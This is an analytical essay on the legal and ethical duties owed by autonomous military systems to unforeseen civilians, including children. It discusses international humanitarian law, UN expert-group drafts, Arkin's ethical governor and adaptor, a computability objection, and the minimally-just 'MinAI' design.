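# Duties of autonomous systems toward unexpected civilians, including children

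## The situation, the rules and who is protected

Armed forces now use autonomous systems, machines that, once started, choose some of their actions from sensor data without a person approving each one. Some carry weapons and others carry only supplies, but any of them may encounter a person nobody planned for, such as a farmer back in his field, a wounded soldier behind a wall or a child. The law and ethics of war protect such people, but both were developed for human soldiers, who could look at the person in front of them and hold their fire. When no soldier is present, someone has to decide beforehand what the machine will do. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and governments disagree about who owes what to the unexpected person, and whether that duty can be written into software, an order or a treaty.

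Three cases illustrate the disagreement. In the missile case, a commander launches a missile that searches a stretch of road for enemy tanks and strikes one it finds. While the missile is in flight, a child walks into the area it is about to hit. In the sentry case, an armed robot is guarding the fence of a base when a child approaches it in the dark. In the truck case, an unarmed self-driving truck is carrying food and ammunition to a forward unit when a child runs out in front of it.

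### Three ways to be unexpected

The remedy depends on who failed to expect the child, and when. Sometimes the designers never considered children, so nobody tested an autonomous sentry's sensors on a person a metre tall or asked what an autonomous truck should do when someone runs out from behind a parked car. An officer in the field can do little about a gap that the designers could have closed years earlier. The safeguard is to test the system on difficult cases before deployment.

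In other cases the designers considered children, but the planners did not know one was present, for example when a family is sheltering in a barn that the map marks as empty. Protection then has to come from reconnaissance, from choosing another weapon, or from giving the machine a smaller area and less time to work in. Sometimes designers and planners both did their jobs, and the child arrived after launch. The only useful safeguards then are those that still work in the last minutes or seconds: a sensor that detects the child, a radio link through which an operator can call off the strike, or a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disarm itself.

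The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has drafted measures of each sort. It meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The group's provisional draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), asked states to test these weapons in realistic simulations, to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and to ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can neutralise itself. The group adopted a final version in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that this version no longer refers to design and development, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. This omission matters most for children whom the designers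 overlooked. But the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the final text still contains measures for various stages of a weapon's life, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

A civilian's presence can be unexpected but still foreseeable, and this distinction matters a great deal in law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, takes a strict position in its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*: whoever activates an autonomous weapon must allow for every reasonably foreseeable and relevant change between activation and strike. A commander who sends an autonomous missile over a road that refugees walk every morning cannot use surprise as a defence when one of them is on it, even if nobody knew of that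 particular person.

### Which machines are autonomous weapons

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated" combination of one or more weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. Engaging a target means applying force to it. The description still applies if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, or if the system can be used merely to injure people or destroy objects.

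Such a weapon works from a "target profile", the ICRC's term for a generalised pattern such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure the surroundings, and it strikes when the readings match the profile. The technology can be crude. The ICRC counts landmines as autonomous weapons because the victim sets off the mine and nobody chooses who that will be. It also counts some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship.

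The September 2026 wording differs in ways that affect all three cases. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog EJIL:Talk!. It now refers to a weapon capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". From that phrase alone, it is unclear whether a sentry robot armed only to wound would count. The wording also replaces "functionally integrated" with components "operating together". Sari thinks this is looser because, in a network of sensors and weapons, any device that can feed data into an attack might count as part of an autonomous weapon. On that reading, even the truck could fall within the definition if its cameras supplied data to a weapon elsewhere.

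The core has stayed the same through these drafts, and it is enough for most purposes. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without a person intervening in those steps. That separates it from three neighbours:

- A remote-controlled weapon may fly or drive far from its operator, but the operator picks the target and decides to fire. With an autonomous weapon, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person in charge may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where.
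- Software that only suggests targets leaves the attack to people. The UN's disarmament office gives the example, in UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, of a vision system that points out notable objects to its human operator and has no capacity to respond to them itself.
- A vehicle that steers itself is autonomous in navigation only. The ICRC does not treat that, or a missile's ability to lock on to a target that a person has already chosen, as enough to make an autonomous weapon.

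An autonomous weapon is still autonomous when a person supervises it. Writers on the subject distinguish between a person "in the loop", who decides on each use of force, a person "on the loop", who watches and can override, and weapons "out of the loop", which run with no operator. A supervised sentry that fires unless someone stops it still selects and engages targets without human intervention. Almost all autonomous weapons in use today have such a supervisor, the ICRC reports, and militaries typically use them against missiles, radars or warships, mostly in places without civilians. The three cases fall outside these practices.

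### The rules on attack

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. According to the ICRC, the protocol's central rules are also customary law, so they bind states that never joined it.

The first rule is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits making civilians the object of an attack. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include those not aimed at a specific military objective and those using weapons that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC gives the example of soldiers who have taken over ordinary utility trucks, and an enemy who sets an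 autonomous weapon to strike trucks of that shape. Families fleeing the fighting may be driving the same model. A weapon tuned to the sonar signature of a military submarine runs less risk of hitting a merchant ship, because a submarine is military by nature and resembles little else.

People are harder to classify than submarines because their protection can depend on their conduct and intent. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in hostilities and regains it when they stop. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he means to sell them, but loses it for as long as the act lasts if he means to help the enemy. The theft would look the same on camera in either case. Fighters gain protection when they surrender or when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless, which can happen within seconds. Non-combatants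 in the moral sense therefore include some people in uniform. Under the protocol, anyone whose civilian status remains in doubt is presumed to be a civilian.

The proportionality rule protects civilians who are not the target of an attack. Article 51 forbids an attack if the civilian harm it may be expected to cause would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a single supply lorry is parked beside a full school. The lorry is a lawful target, but an army must not attack it if the blast would probably kill dozens of pupils. Expected harm includes reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its electricity.

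Proportionality depends on the civilian harm expected at the moment of decision, so a child's death does not make an attack disproportionate in hindsight if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. But a commander who does not know where or when the missile will strike has trouble estimating whom it may hurt. The ICRC concludes that commanders can assess proportionality only under tight limits on targets, area and time.

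Article 57 requires feasible precautions, the practical steps that help armed forces follow the other two rules. Article 36, a British organisation named after the protocol's article on reviewing new weapons, summarises them in a 2019 note. Armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians, do "everything feasible" to verify their targets, and choose weapons, methods and targets so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also be ready to suspend or cancel an attack. An army planning to destroy a bridge might send a drone to look at it first and then strike at night, when the market traders have gone home.

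Each of the three cases tests a different rule. A tank is a lawful target, so the missile can satisfy distinction and still kill the child as a bystander. Proportionality and the commander's precautions are what protect her. At the fence, the danger is that the robot mistakes the child herself for a target, which is a problem of distinction. The rules on attack do not govern the truck, because Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and a road accident hardly fits that definition. The duty of constant care does apply, because it covers military operations in general, including moving ammunition to the front. The law therefore regulates the truck, though much less than the missile.

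States and lawyers disagree on whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it or only when it selects something to hit. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because people must make the legal assessments and have no later chance to make them. If that is right, the commander in the missile case had to think about passing children before launch. If the attack begins only at target selection, it may begin when no one is paying attention. The ICRC's view seems better for that reason, but it places a heavy burden on the person who activates the weapon.

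### The moral ideas behind the rules

The law on attacks has a moral counterpart in non-combatant immunity, the principle that nobody may intentionally kill people who are not fighting. The political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, describes it as a claim that non-combatants hold against combatants. Combatants lack that claim against each other during combat. The principle still allows some unintended harm, because otherwise almost any war near a town would be wrong.

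The doctrine of double effect separates harm that a person intends from harm that she foresees but does not intend. In the version by Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped the modern debate, a soldier may cause the death of non-combatants only if he does not intend it or use it as a means to his goal. The harm must also be proportionate to the good achieved, and the soldier must have taken due care, which means reducing the risk to civilians even at some sacrifice to himself.

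Leveringhaus illustrates the difference with two bombers. Tim bombs non-combatants to frighten the enemy into surrender. Tom bombs a munitions factory, knowing that people who live nearby will die. Tom's raid would have worked just as well if the neighbours had all been away that day, but Tim's plan depends on killing people. On a view that goes back to Kant, Tim, unlike Tom, treats his victims as mere tools. Leveringhaus reports this reasoning with some reserve, and other philosophers have challenged Walzer's distinction between combatants and non-combatants.

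The unexpected child fits neither bomber's case, because nobody intends her death or foresees hers in particular. If a sentry robot shoots her as an intruder, her death is not a side effect of hitting somebody else, since the robot fired at her, yet its owner never meant to kill a child. People do foresee the risk, however. Leveringhaus rejects the idea that nobody is to blame when an autonomous weapon goes wrong, because those who deploy it know that it may behave in ways they cannot predict, and they impose that risk on everyone in its path. The risk may be reasonable or reckless, so the moral question about the child is mostly whether people took enough care before the machine started.

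### Three views and what divides them

The first view is that engineers can build restraint into the machine, so that it refuses wrongful uses of force, perhaps more dependably than a frightened soldier would. Leveringhaus calls the underlying argument humanitarian because it promises stricter obedience to the rules and fewer deaths, and Russia has told the UN talks that autonomous weapons have such advantages. The second view is that only people can bear the duty, whatever the machine does. The experts' December 2025 draft supports the legal part of this view, saying that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The third view is that protecting people means keeping autonomous weapons away from them. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at human beings and confines the rest to places without civilians, and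 *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's blog, renewed the call for a ban in December 2026. Two weeks earlier, states had agreed only to two more years of talks, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

A government could combine these views by holding commanders responsible, fitting its weapons with a refusal mechanism and fencing off the area. The views differ on what to rely on when one of these safeguards fails. Building restraint into the sentry does little unless its sensors can tell a child from a fighter and somebody has decided what it does when the readings are unclear. Leveringhaus doubted in 2022 that a machine could ever judge who is a legitimate target, though he thought machines could already tell people from objects very reliably. Holding the commander to the duty assumes that, when she activated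 the weapon, she could have judged a strike that came an hour later somewhere down the road. Efforts to keep people away can fail because small children do not read warning signs.

Other questions arise under all three views. One is whether a child is owed more than any other civilian. Another is whether a robot, which has no life to lose, should hold its fire when a soldier could fairly shoot to save himself. A third is whether a machine that finds a child in danger must also help her.

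## The view that restraint can be built into the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed software meant to build restraint into robots. He hypothesized that a robot could treat civilians more humanely than soldiers do. He proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. The money paid for an opinion survey on lethal robots, a design for what Arkin called an artificial "conscience", and a prototype that ran in simulation.

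### Why a machine might do better than a soldier

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin thinks it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings to keep to the laws of war in the horror of battle, even after training. Soldiers get frightened, angry and frustrated, want revenge for lost friends, and may shoot before checking who is there. A robot needs no fear or anger, and it can wait for a better look because it need not protect itself. Its sensors could include radar that penetrates walls, and it could combine reports from many sources faster than a person can.

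Arkin also argues that robots need not be vulnerable to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe and neglect whatever contradicts it. He cites the belief that this contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He adds that a robot serving beside soldiers could report their violations, and that its presence alone might make them behave better.

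Arkin expects a robot to behave more ethically than soldiers in similar circumstances, but not perfectly. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he adds that a machine might follow the law of war without copying full human moral faculties. On this view, a sentry robot has to refrain from shooting a child but does not have to understand why her death would be terrible.

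Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, reports that 66% of respondents to his opinion survey wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. More than half found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, whether in open warfare or in covert operations. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his 20s or 30s with a positive attitude to technology, so the figures are a poor guide to what people in a war zone would accept.

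### The evidence on soldiers' conduct

For evidence on soldiers, Arkin relies on a survey that a US Army mental health team carried out in Iraq between August and October 2006. The team gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. Harben (2007) reports in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that this was the first such team to examine the troops' ethical behaviour.

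About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging Iraqi property, when it was not necessary. Some 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture, either to save a comrade or to obtain important information. Just under 10% said that their unit modified the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire, to get the mission done. On other questions the two services differed:

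| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

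The survey also supports Arkin's claim about emotion. Troops with high anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low anger, and violations were more common among those who had lost a team member. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* also reported that misconduct became more frequent as stress rose.

The military interpreted the survey more favorably. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes a speaker who said that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, and who credited leadership and training. That claim is hard to reconcile with the tenth of troops who admitted misconduct. But the survey was partly meant to improve training, and the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, covered strategies for doing so.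 Better training is an alternative to using robots. Arkin can answer that the troops who did not know how to respond had already received ethics training.

A bigger problem is that the survey mostly measures hostility, while an unexpected child is more likely to be killed by mistake. Arkin borrows a list of reasons people kill civilians in war, which includes genocidal thinking, revenge, recklessness, human error and accident. He calls these forms of thinking alien to artificial intelligence. That is fair for revenge, but an error is not a form of thinking, and machines make errors too.

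Removing emotion may also remove some protection for civilians. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's 1947 claim that only 15% of 400 American soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. He presents this as evidence of how hard it is to create fighters. A soldier's reluctance to shoot may save a civilian in the line of fire, but a robot has no such reluctance, so its designers must build in any restraint it shows.

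### How the ethical governor works

Arkin put that restraint into an ethical governor, a software module that blocks a proposed use of force unless it passes coded rules. He took the name from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a "bolt-on" component between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries out its commands. Before a weapon fires, the process runs as follows:

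1. The control software proposes an action, such as firing at a tank. In the prototype it proposed an attack on every enemy target it had identified, so all the restraint had to come from the governor.
2. An evidence module turns sensor readings, mission data and outside intelligence into true-or-false statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted area or near a hospital. The perception software also labels each possible target as a combatant or non-combatant and gives a degree of certainty. If the certainty falls below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can move to get a better view.
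3. A constraint interpreter compares these statements with two sets of rules. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations come from the rules of engagement and specify which targets the robot must attack on this mission.
4. If the rules allow an attack, a further module estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a way of attacking that keeps it within limits.
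5. A gate called the lethality permitter lets the command through or suppresses it. After a suppression, the governor reports the rule responsible to the planning software and the human commander.

The condition for firing can be written as a formula:

Fire = D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". D is true if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F stands for a prohibition and is true if the attack would break it. Each O stands for an obligation and is true if the orders require the attack. P is true if a proportionate way of attacking exists. Force is allowed only if every F is false and at least one O is true. The check also assumes that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that military necessity exists and that a person has accepted responsibility.

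The obligation clause makes the governor stricter than a simple list of forbidden acts. If an armed man breaks no rule by standing where he is and belongs to no class of target in the orders, every O is false and the robot holds its fire. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that permission alone is inadequate. Requiring commanders to specify what the robot must attack also makes it easier to identify who is responsible for an attack.

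The proportionality module starts with the most effective weapon and tries each release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, estimates casualties and damage for the rest, and keeps the least harmful. It then compares the expected harm from that position with the target's importance, which planners score from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a target at level 1 justified no civilian harm, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. If the harm is too great, the module moves on to a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack.

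Arkin and his colleagues base this on Walzer's requirement of due care, also known as double intention. The algorithm meets this requirement only in part, because it stops at the first weapon whose expected harm is acceptable and never checks whether a weaker one would spare more people.

### After the strike and before the mission

The governor acts before the robot fires, and a second module, the ethical adaptor, restricts the robot's weapons after unexpected harm. The adaptor keeps a running score that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they stress that it is only a variable and that the robot feels nothing.

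After each strike the robot estimates the actual damage from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground. It compares this with the damage predicted before the strike, and if the actual figure exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the score rises. Criticism from operators can raise it too. The amount added is

Guilt = a(β − θ)

where β is a weighted total of the harm, θ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission, and a is a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the mission. The total takes in friendly casualties, non-combatant casualties, and the civilian deaths and damage beyond what the target's importance allowed. It also includes a term for operators' input.

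The score never falls by itself during a mission. As it grows, the robot loses its weapons, the most destructive first. Once the score reaches a maximum, the robot can still scout but may not fire again until people have reviewed its actions, unless an operator explicitly takes responsibility for an override.

The formula is troubling because it allows a lower factor *a* for more important missions, so the same deaths can add less to the score. Suppose a strike kills two bystanders and the total comes to 40 points above the threshold. The score rises by 30 with a factor of 0.75, but by only 10 with a factor of 0.25. If the governor correctly predicted those deaths and allowed the strike anyway, the comparison adds nothing to the score, because no harm was unexpected.

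*Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, published by the technology ethics institute IEET, objects that such software starts working only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. This is correct, and Arkin accepts it. The adaptor does nothing for the first family the weapon harms, though it may protect families who encounter the weapon later.

Before launch, the responsibility advisor checks the operator's authorisation and the date of her training. She chooses a mission that a superior has approved. She then reads a plain-language description of each obligation to use force, with related cases from the news, and accepts each obligation individually. The advisor also shows her any prohibitions that have changed since her training. Finally, she types her name to accept responsibility.

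The advisor also handles overrides. Allowing force that the governor has blocked should require two people, ideally the operator and her immediate superior, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. One person can stop an attack without giving a reason. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override that allows force, so that the system can err only on the side of not firing.

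### What the simulations tested

The team ran these modules in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. In one scenario, a drone was authorized to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside designated zones. It detected enemy fighters gathered at a funeral. The control software proposed an attack, the governor matched the cemetery to the rule protecting cultural landmarks, and the gate suppressed the command. The scenario was loosely based on a 2006 event in which the American military decided, without such software, not to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral.

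Another scenario placed an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The drone carried missiles and 500-pound bombs. The governor rejected positions from which a bomb would damage either building and found one that would spare both. People in the taxi might still die, but the governor allowed the strike because the target was important enough to justify limited civilian harm. A smaller missile might have spared the taxi, but in the team's hypothetical figures it had a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb. The missile endangered civilians within 20 feet and the bomb within 2,000 feet.

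To test the adaptor, the team simulated an unmanned helicopter armed with bombs, missiles and a chain gun. The helicopter bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties, and ground forces then found two dead non-combatants. The team acknowledged that the thresholds and weights were arbitrary placeholders. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* cites only simulation results as a demonstration of the adaptor.

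The responsibility advisor had an even smaller test, in which an experimenter played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for two missions. One was the funeral, and the other re-enacted a video in which an American helicopter crew wounded a man and then received instructions to kill him. Later experiments would have to test whether real operators followed the law more closely when they used the advisor.

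These tests show that the software can apply rules to facts it has been given, but not that a robot can establish the facts, because the simulator supplied the scene and the governor received targets already identified. They also did not compare the robot with soldiers, a comparison central to Arkin's hypothesis. Arkin never claimed that the tests showed more than this, and the conclusion of his 2007 technical report calls these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*).

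### The child in the impact area

In a hypothetical case, the missile searching a road for tanks has a governor inside it. The missile finds a tank and identifies it with high certainty. The orders require attacks on tanks, so one obligation is true, and no hospital or cultural landmark is nearby.

If the child is already on the road and the sensors detect her, the software counts her as one expected civilian casualty. The missile has a single warhead, so the software can vary only things like the angle and timing of the attack. If the tank is a level 1 target and every option endangers her, the governor blocks the strike. At level 2 or above, it may count one death as "low" harm and let the missile continue. So a governor that works perfectly can still allow a strike that kills a child it has detected. The law of war might also allow it. A designer could prohibit any attack with a child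 inside the blast radius by adding one more F to the formula, but deciding to add it would be harder than making the change.

If the child is behind a wall, the governor receives no information about her. It applies its rules as it would for an empty road, and the strike goes ahead. The extra prohibition would not help, because it takes effect only if something has detected her.

The third possibility is that she arrives after the decision to strike. The prototype governor checked commands before the drone released its weapon, so it could not stop a bomb that had already left the aircraft. A governor aboard the missile itself could keep checking for as long as the missile can still turn away, but the funeral and convoy scenarios did not test this. An adaptor aboard the missile would not help, because it restricts the use of weapons only after a strike, and the strike destroys the missile.

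In the sentry case, the governor works best when the robot's sensors cannot establish what is approaching the fence. D is then false, so the robot holds its fire, where a frightened guard might shoot. But if the software classifies the child as an armed intruder with high certainty, and the robot's orders require it to stop intruders by force, the same rules authorise it to shoot.

The governor would not intervene in the truck case, because it examines lethal responses such as firing a weapon, and steering and braking count as ordinary movement. Arkin and his colleagues believe the design could work outside war, in places such as homes and hospitals. But to protect the child in front of the truck, an engineer would first have to treat driving as potentially lethal.

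### Missing facts and missing rules

Arkin's design depends on perception. Arkin and colleagues explicitly assume that a robot can tell targets from non-targets accurately and report its confidence, and they concede that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. They argue that machines should eventually surpass people because they will have faster processors, more kinds of sensors and data from many viewpoints. That prediction has to be tested by measuring error rates in recognition, and the governor is not evidence for or against it. More sensors would probably help a robot find a child behind a wall, but they would help less with a civilian whose protection depends on what he intends, like the weapons thief in the ICRC's example.

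Even with perfect perception, the machine would lack rules for some situations, because nobody can foresee them all. The governor blocked the attack on the funeral because somebody had listed cemeteries as cultural landmarks. If the mourners had been carrying the coffin along an open road, that rule would not have applied, and only the proportionality calculation could have prevented the bombing.

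Arkin has two answers. The first is that the law of war and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid, so simple logic is enough to encode them. The second is that his design keeps the robot from firing when no obligation applies, so an unforeseen situation should lead to restraint.

The second answer is better, but it does not help the unexpected child much, because obligations describe targets and she is part of the surroundings. An order to attack tanks still applies when a child is standing beside one. To protect her, the governor needs a prohibition or a casualty estimate that covers her, and both require someone to have thought of people like her beforehand. Arkin lists translating treaties and battlefield ethics into a form that machines can use among the "daunting problems" that remain. Arkin and colleagues place great responsibility on those who write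 the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code.

### Whether proportionality can be coded

The proportionality rule weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. The prototype avoids this problem by using its fixed table of importance scores and grades of harm. Arkin's team called the table's values purely hypothetical.

Better values would not solve the problem, because military advantage changes during a mission. Destroying a tank that is advancing on a town may bring a large advantage at noon but very little an hour later, when its crew has turned back. A commander on the spot can notice the change, but a score entered before launch stays the same until someone updates it. At level 5, the prototype's table accepted even a high amount of civilian harm.

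Arkin's reply concerns comparing options, which computers do well. The governor compares weapons, aiming points and release positions, and his team claims that it weighs more options than a typical soldier would. This seems right for the narrower task of finding a less harmful way to hit a given target. In the convoy scenario, the search spared a hospital and an apartment building, but people had already decided how many lives the convoy was worth. Coding proportionality therefore means that people make the hardest judgement earlier, when they know less about who will be there.

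### The objection from computability

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that there are moral choices no computer can get right every time, even when it has all the facts. Their argument rests on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. No program can do this correctly for all programs and inputs, a result that builds on Alan Turing's 1936 work on computability.

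Suppose a program A could always predict correctly whether a program would stop on a given input. A second program, A′, could then take any program's code as input and use A to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. If A predicts that it would stop, A′ runs forever. Otherwise, A′ stops. When A′ is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what A predicts. A is wrong in either case, so no such program can exist.

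To turn this into a moral problem, the three researchers imagine an engineer who delivers software for a railway switch. She may have hidden an instruction in it that will one day send a train into a group of workers. A robot has the complete code. It must release her if the software is safe and detain her if it is malicious. There is a right answer, but no algorithm can find it in every case.

Their proof shows that a perfect checker for hidden instructions would also solve the halting problem. For any program B, one can build a new program that runs B for a limited number of steps, with longer inputs allowing more steps. The new program jumps to the harmful instruction if B stops within the limit and ends harmlessly otherwise. Some input therefore triggers the harmful instruction if and only if B eventually stops. A perfect checker could then determine whether any program stops, which is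 impossible.

In the military version, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles and are causing mass crashes. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the code and must use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious. Any such drone will fail in at least some cases.

The theorem is sound, but it does little to weaken Arkin's case. It refutes the claim that a machine could always act rightly, but Arkin never claimed this. It concerns a machine that must judge arbitrary software, whereas the governor checks a finite list of rules against a finite list of statements and searches a limited set of weapons and positions, so it always finishes. The proof also does not show that people do better, a question that Englert and colleagues deliberately leave open. They grant that the impossible cases might be rare and artificial, and the theorem does not rule out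 a machine that can recognise a child on a road.

The result matters more for those who must approve such weapons, because no general-purpose program can certify every piece of weapon software that a manufacturer might submit. Englert and colleagues therefore recommend that the manufacturer supply a precise specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. This is possible because engineers can write a program with its proof in mind. The proof would guarantee that the governor follows its rules, but not that the rules or the sensor data are right. Englert and colleagues also fear that governments will misuse the theorem to excuse an unlawful killing as a provably unavoidable exception.

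They support a ban on autonomous weapons, but Arkin opposed one in a 2015 article, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties, So Calling for a Ban Now Is Premature*. He has conceded that such weapons might make wars easier to start, be attacked by hackers or fall into the wrong hands, and he has warned against rushing to deploy them. His case is stronger for continuing the research than for sending an armed robot where children may be, because it still lacks a test in which the robot has to find the child itself.

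## Machine designs that do less or look further ahead

Arkin's ethical governor has to determine whether an attack is permissible, which requires detailed rules, accurate facts and a way to weigh lives against military advantage. Some researchers instead want the machine to recognise only a few plain reasons to stop. Others have it predict the results of its actions, follow written rules in English or keep a running account of its behaviour.

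### Minimal restraint

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), the Australian defence researchers Galliott and Scholz begin with the harm that ordinary weapons already do, such as a missile that struck a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train came past. They ask why a weapon with an advanced seeker, the sensor that guides it to its target, could not spot a red cross and abort. They propose MinAI, short for minimally-just autonomy using AI, in which the machine may refuse or abort a plainly wrongful attack but never chooses a target.

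People pick the target through the normal military process and pass the data to the weapon. The weapon's software then checks the target area for a short list of protected things: emblems such as the red cross and red crescent, signs of surrender, and places such as schools, hospitals and religious sites, whose locations programmers can load beforehand. The list may also include fighters who are out of action. If something on the list turns up unexpectedly, the weapon does not carry out the attack as ordered. It switches to a fail-safe action that people specified in advance and logs the event for review.

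A minimally restrained weapon has a much simpler task than the governor. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of the field, concludes that no known governor could work out whether a response is proportionate. The minimally restrained weapon only has to detect whether one of the listed things is there, without judging proportionality, scoring the target's importance or interpreting orders. Scholz and Galliott, in *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of the argument, concede that these recognition tasks range from easy to difficult. Recognizing a red cross on a white roof is presumably among the easier ones, and recognizing a wounded man lying still in a ditch among the harder.

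The mistakes are also less dangerous. A robot that picks its own targets can start a wrongful attack, but a minimally restrained weapon can only fail to stop an attack that people ordered. If it overlooks an emblem, the people underneath are no worse off than they would be with an ordinary missile.

But the list does not cover the cases that motivate it. The passengers on the train displayed no emblem and were not surrendering, and the railway bridge was not a protected site like a hospital. Under the published list, the bomb would have continued unless somebody had added passenger trains. The same is true of the child who walks onto the road in the missile case. Galliott and Scholz present a conceptual model and no test results, so they have not shown that it works even for emblems.

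### False confidence and false emblems

A commander who trusts the weapon to turn away may check less carefully before launching it. Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 strikes would hit protected people, and the software stops 8 of them, leaving 2. If commanders then become less careful and the 10 rises to 50, the software stops 40 and 10 remain, as many as there would have been originally without the software. In general, a safeguard that catches a share *s* of the mistakes loses its whole benefit once the mistakes grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), so one that catches half of them loses its benefit once they double.

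Galliott and Scholz raise a similar worry about more ambitious systems, whose operators might lose their own skill at making moral decisions. They expect normal targeting procedures to control the risks of MinAI. That works if commanders keep checking as they would without the software, but nothing in the design makes them do so. Test results could add to the problem. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of autonomous weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure, and the same warning applies to supporters. For example, a seeker that finds every clean emblem on a test range may miss a dusty one in a bombed street.

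An enemy could also paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz classify this as perfidy (feigning protected status), which Article 37 of Additional Protocol I covers. They add that armies can check suspicious sites against the Red Cross's own information and watch for emblems that suddenly appear. The weapon reacts only to unexpected emblems, so the strike can go ahead if planners have already examined the store and judged the emblem false.

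These replies cover emblems noticed before launch. A soldier who unrolls a sheet painted with an emblem while the missile is in the air will still stop the strike. That error is tolerable for civilians, because the attacker loses only one strike. But an army that keeps losing strikes this way will be tempted to switch the software off, which would remove its protection from real hospitals too.

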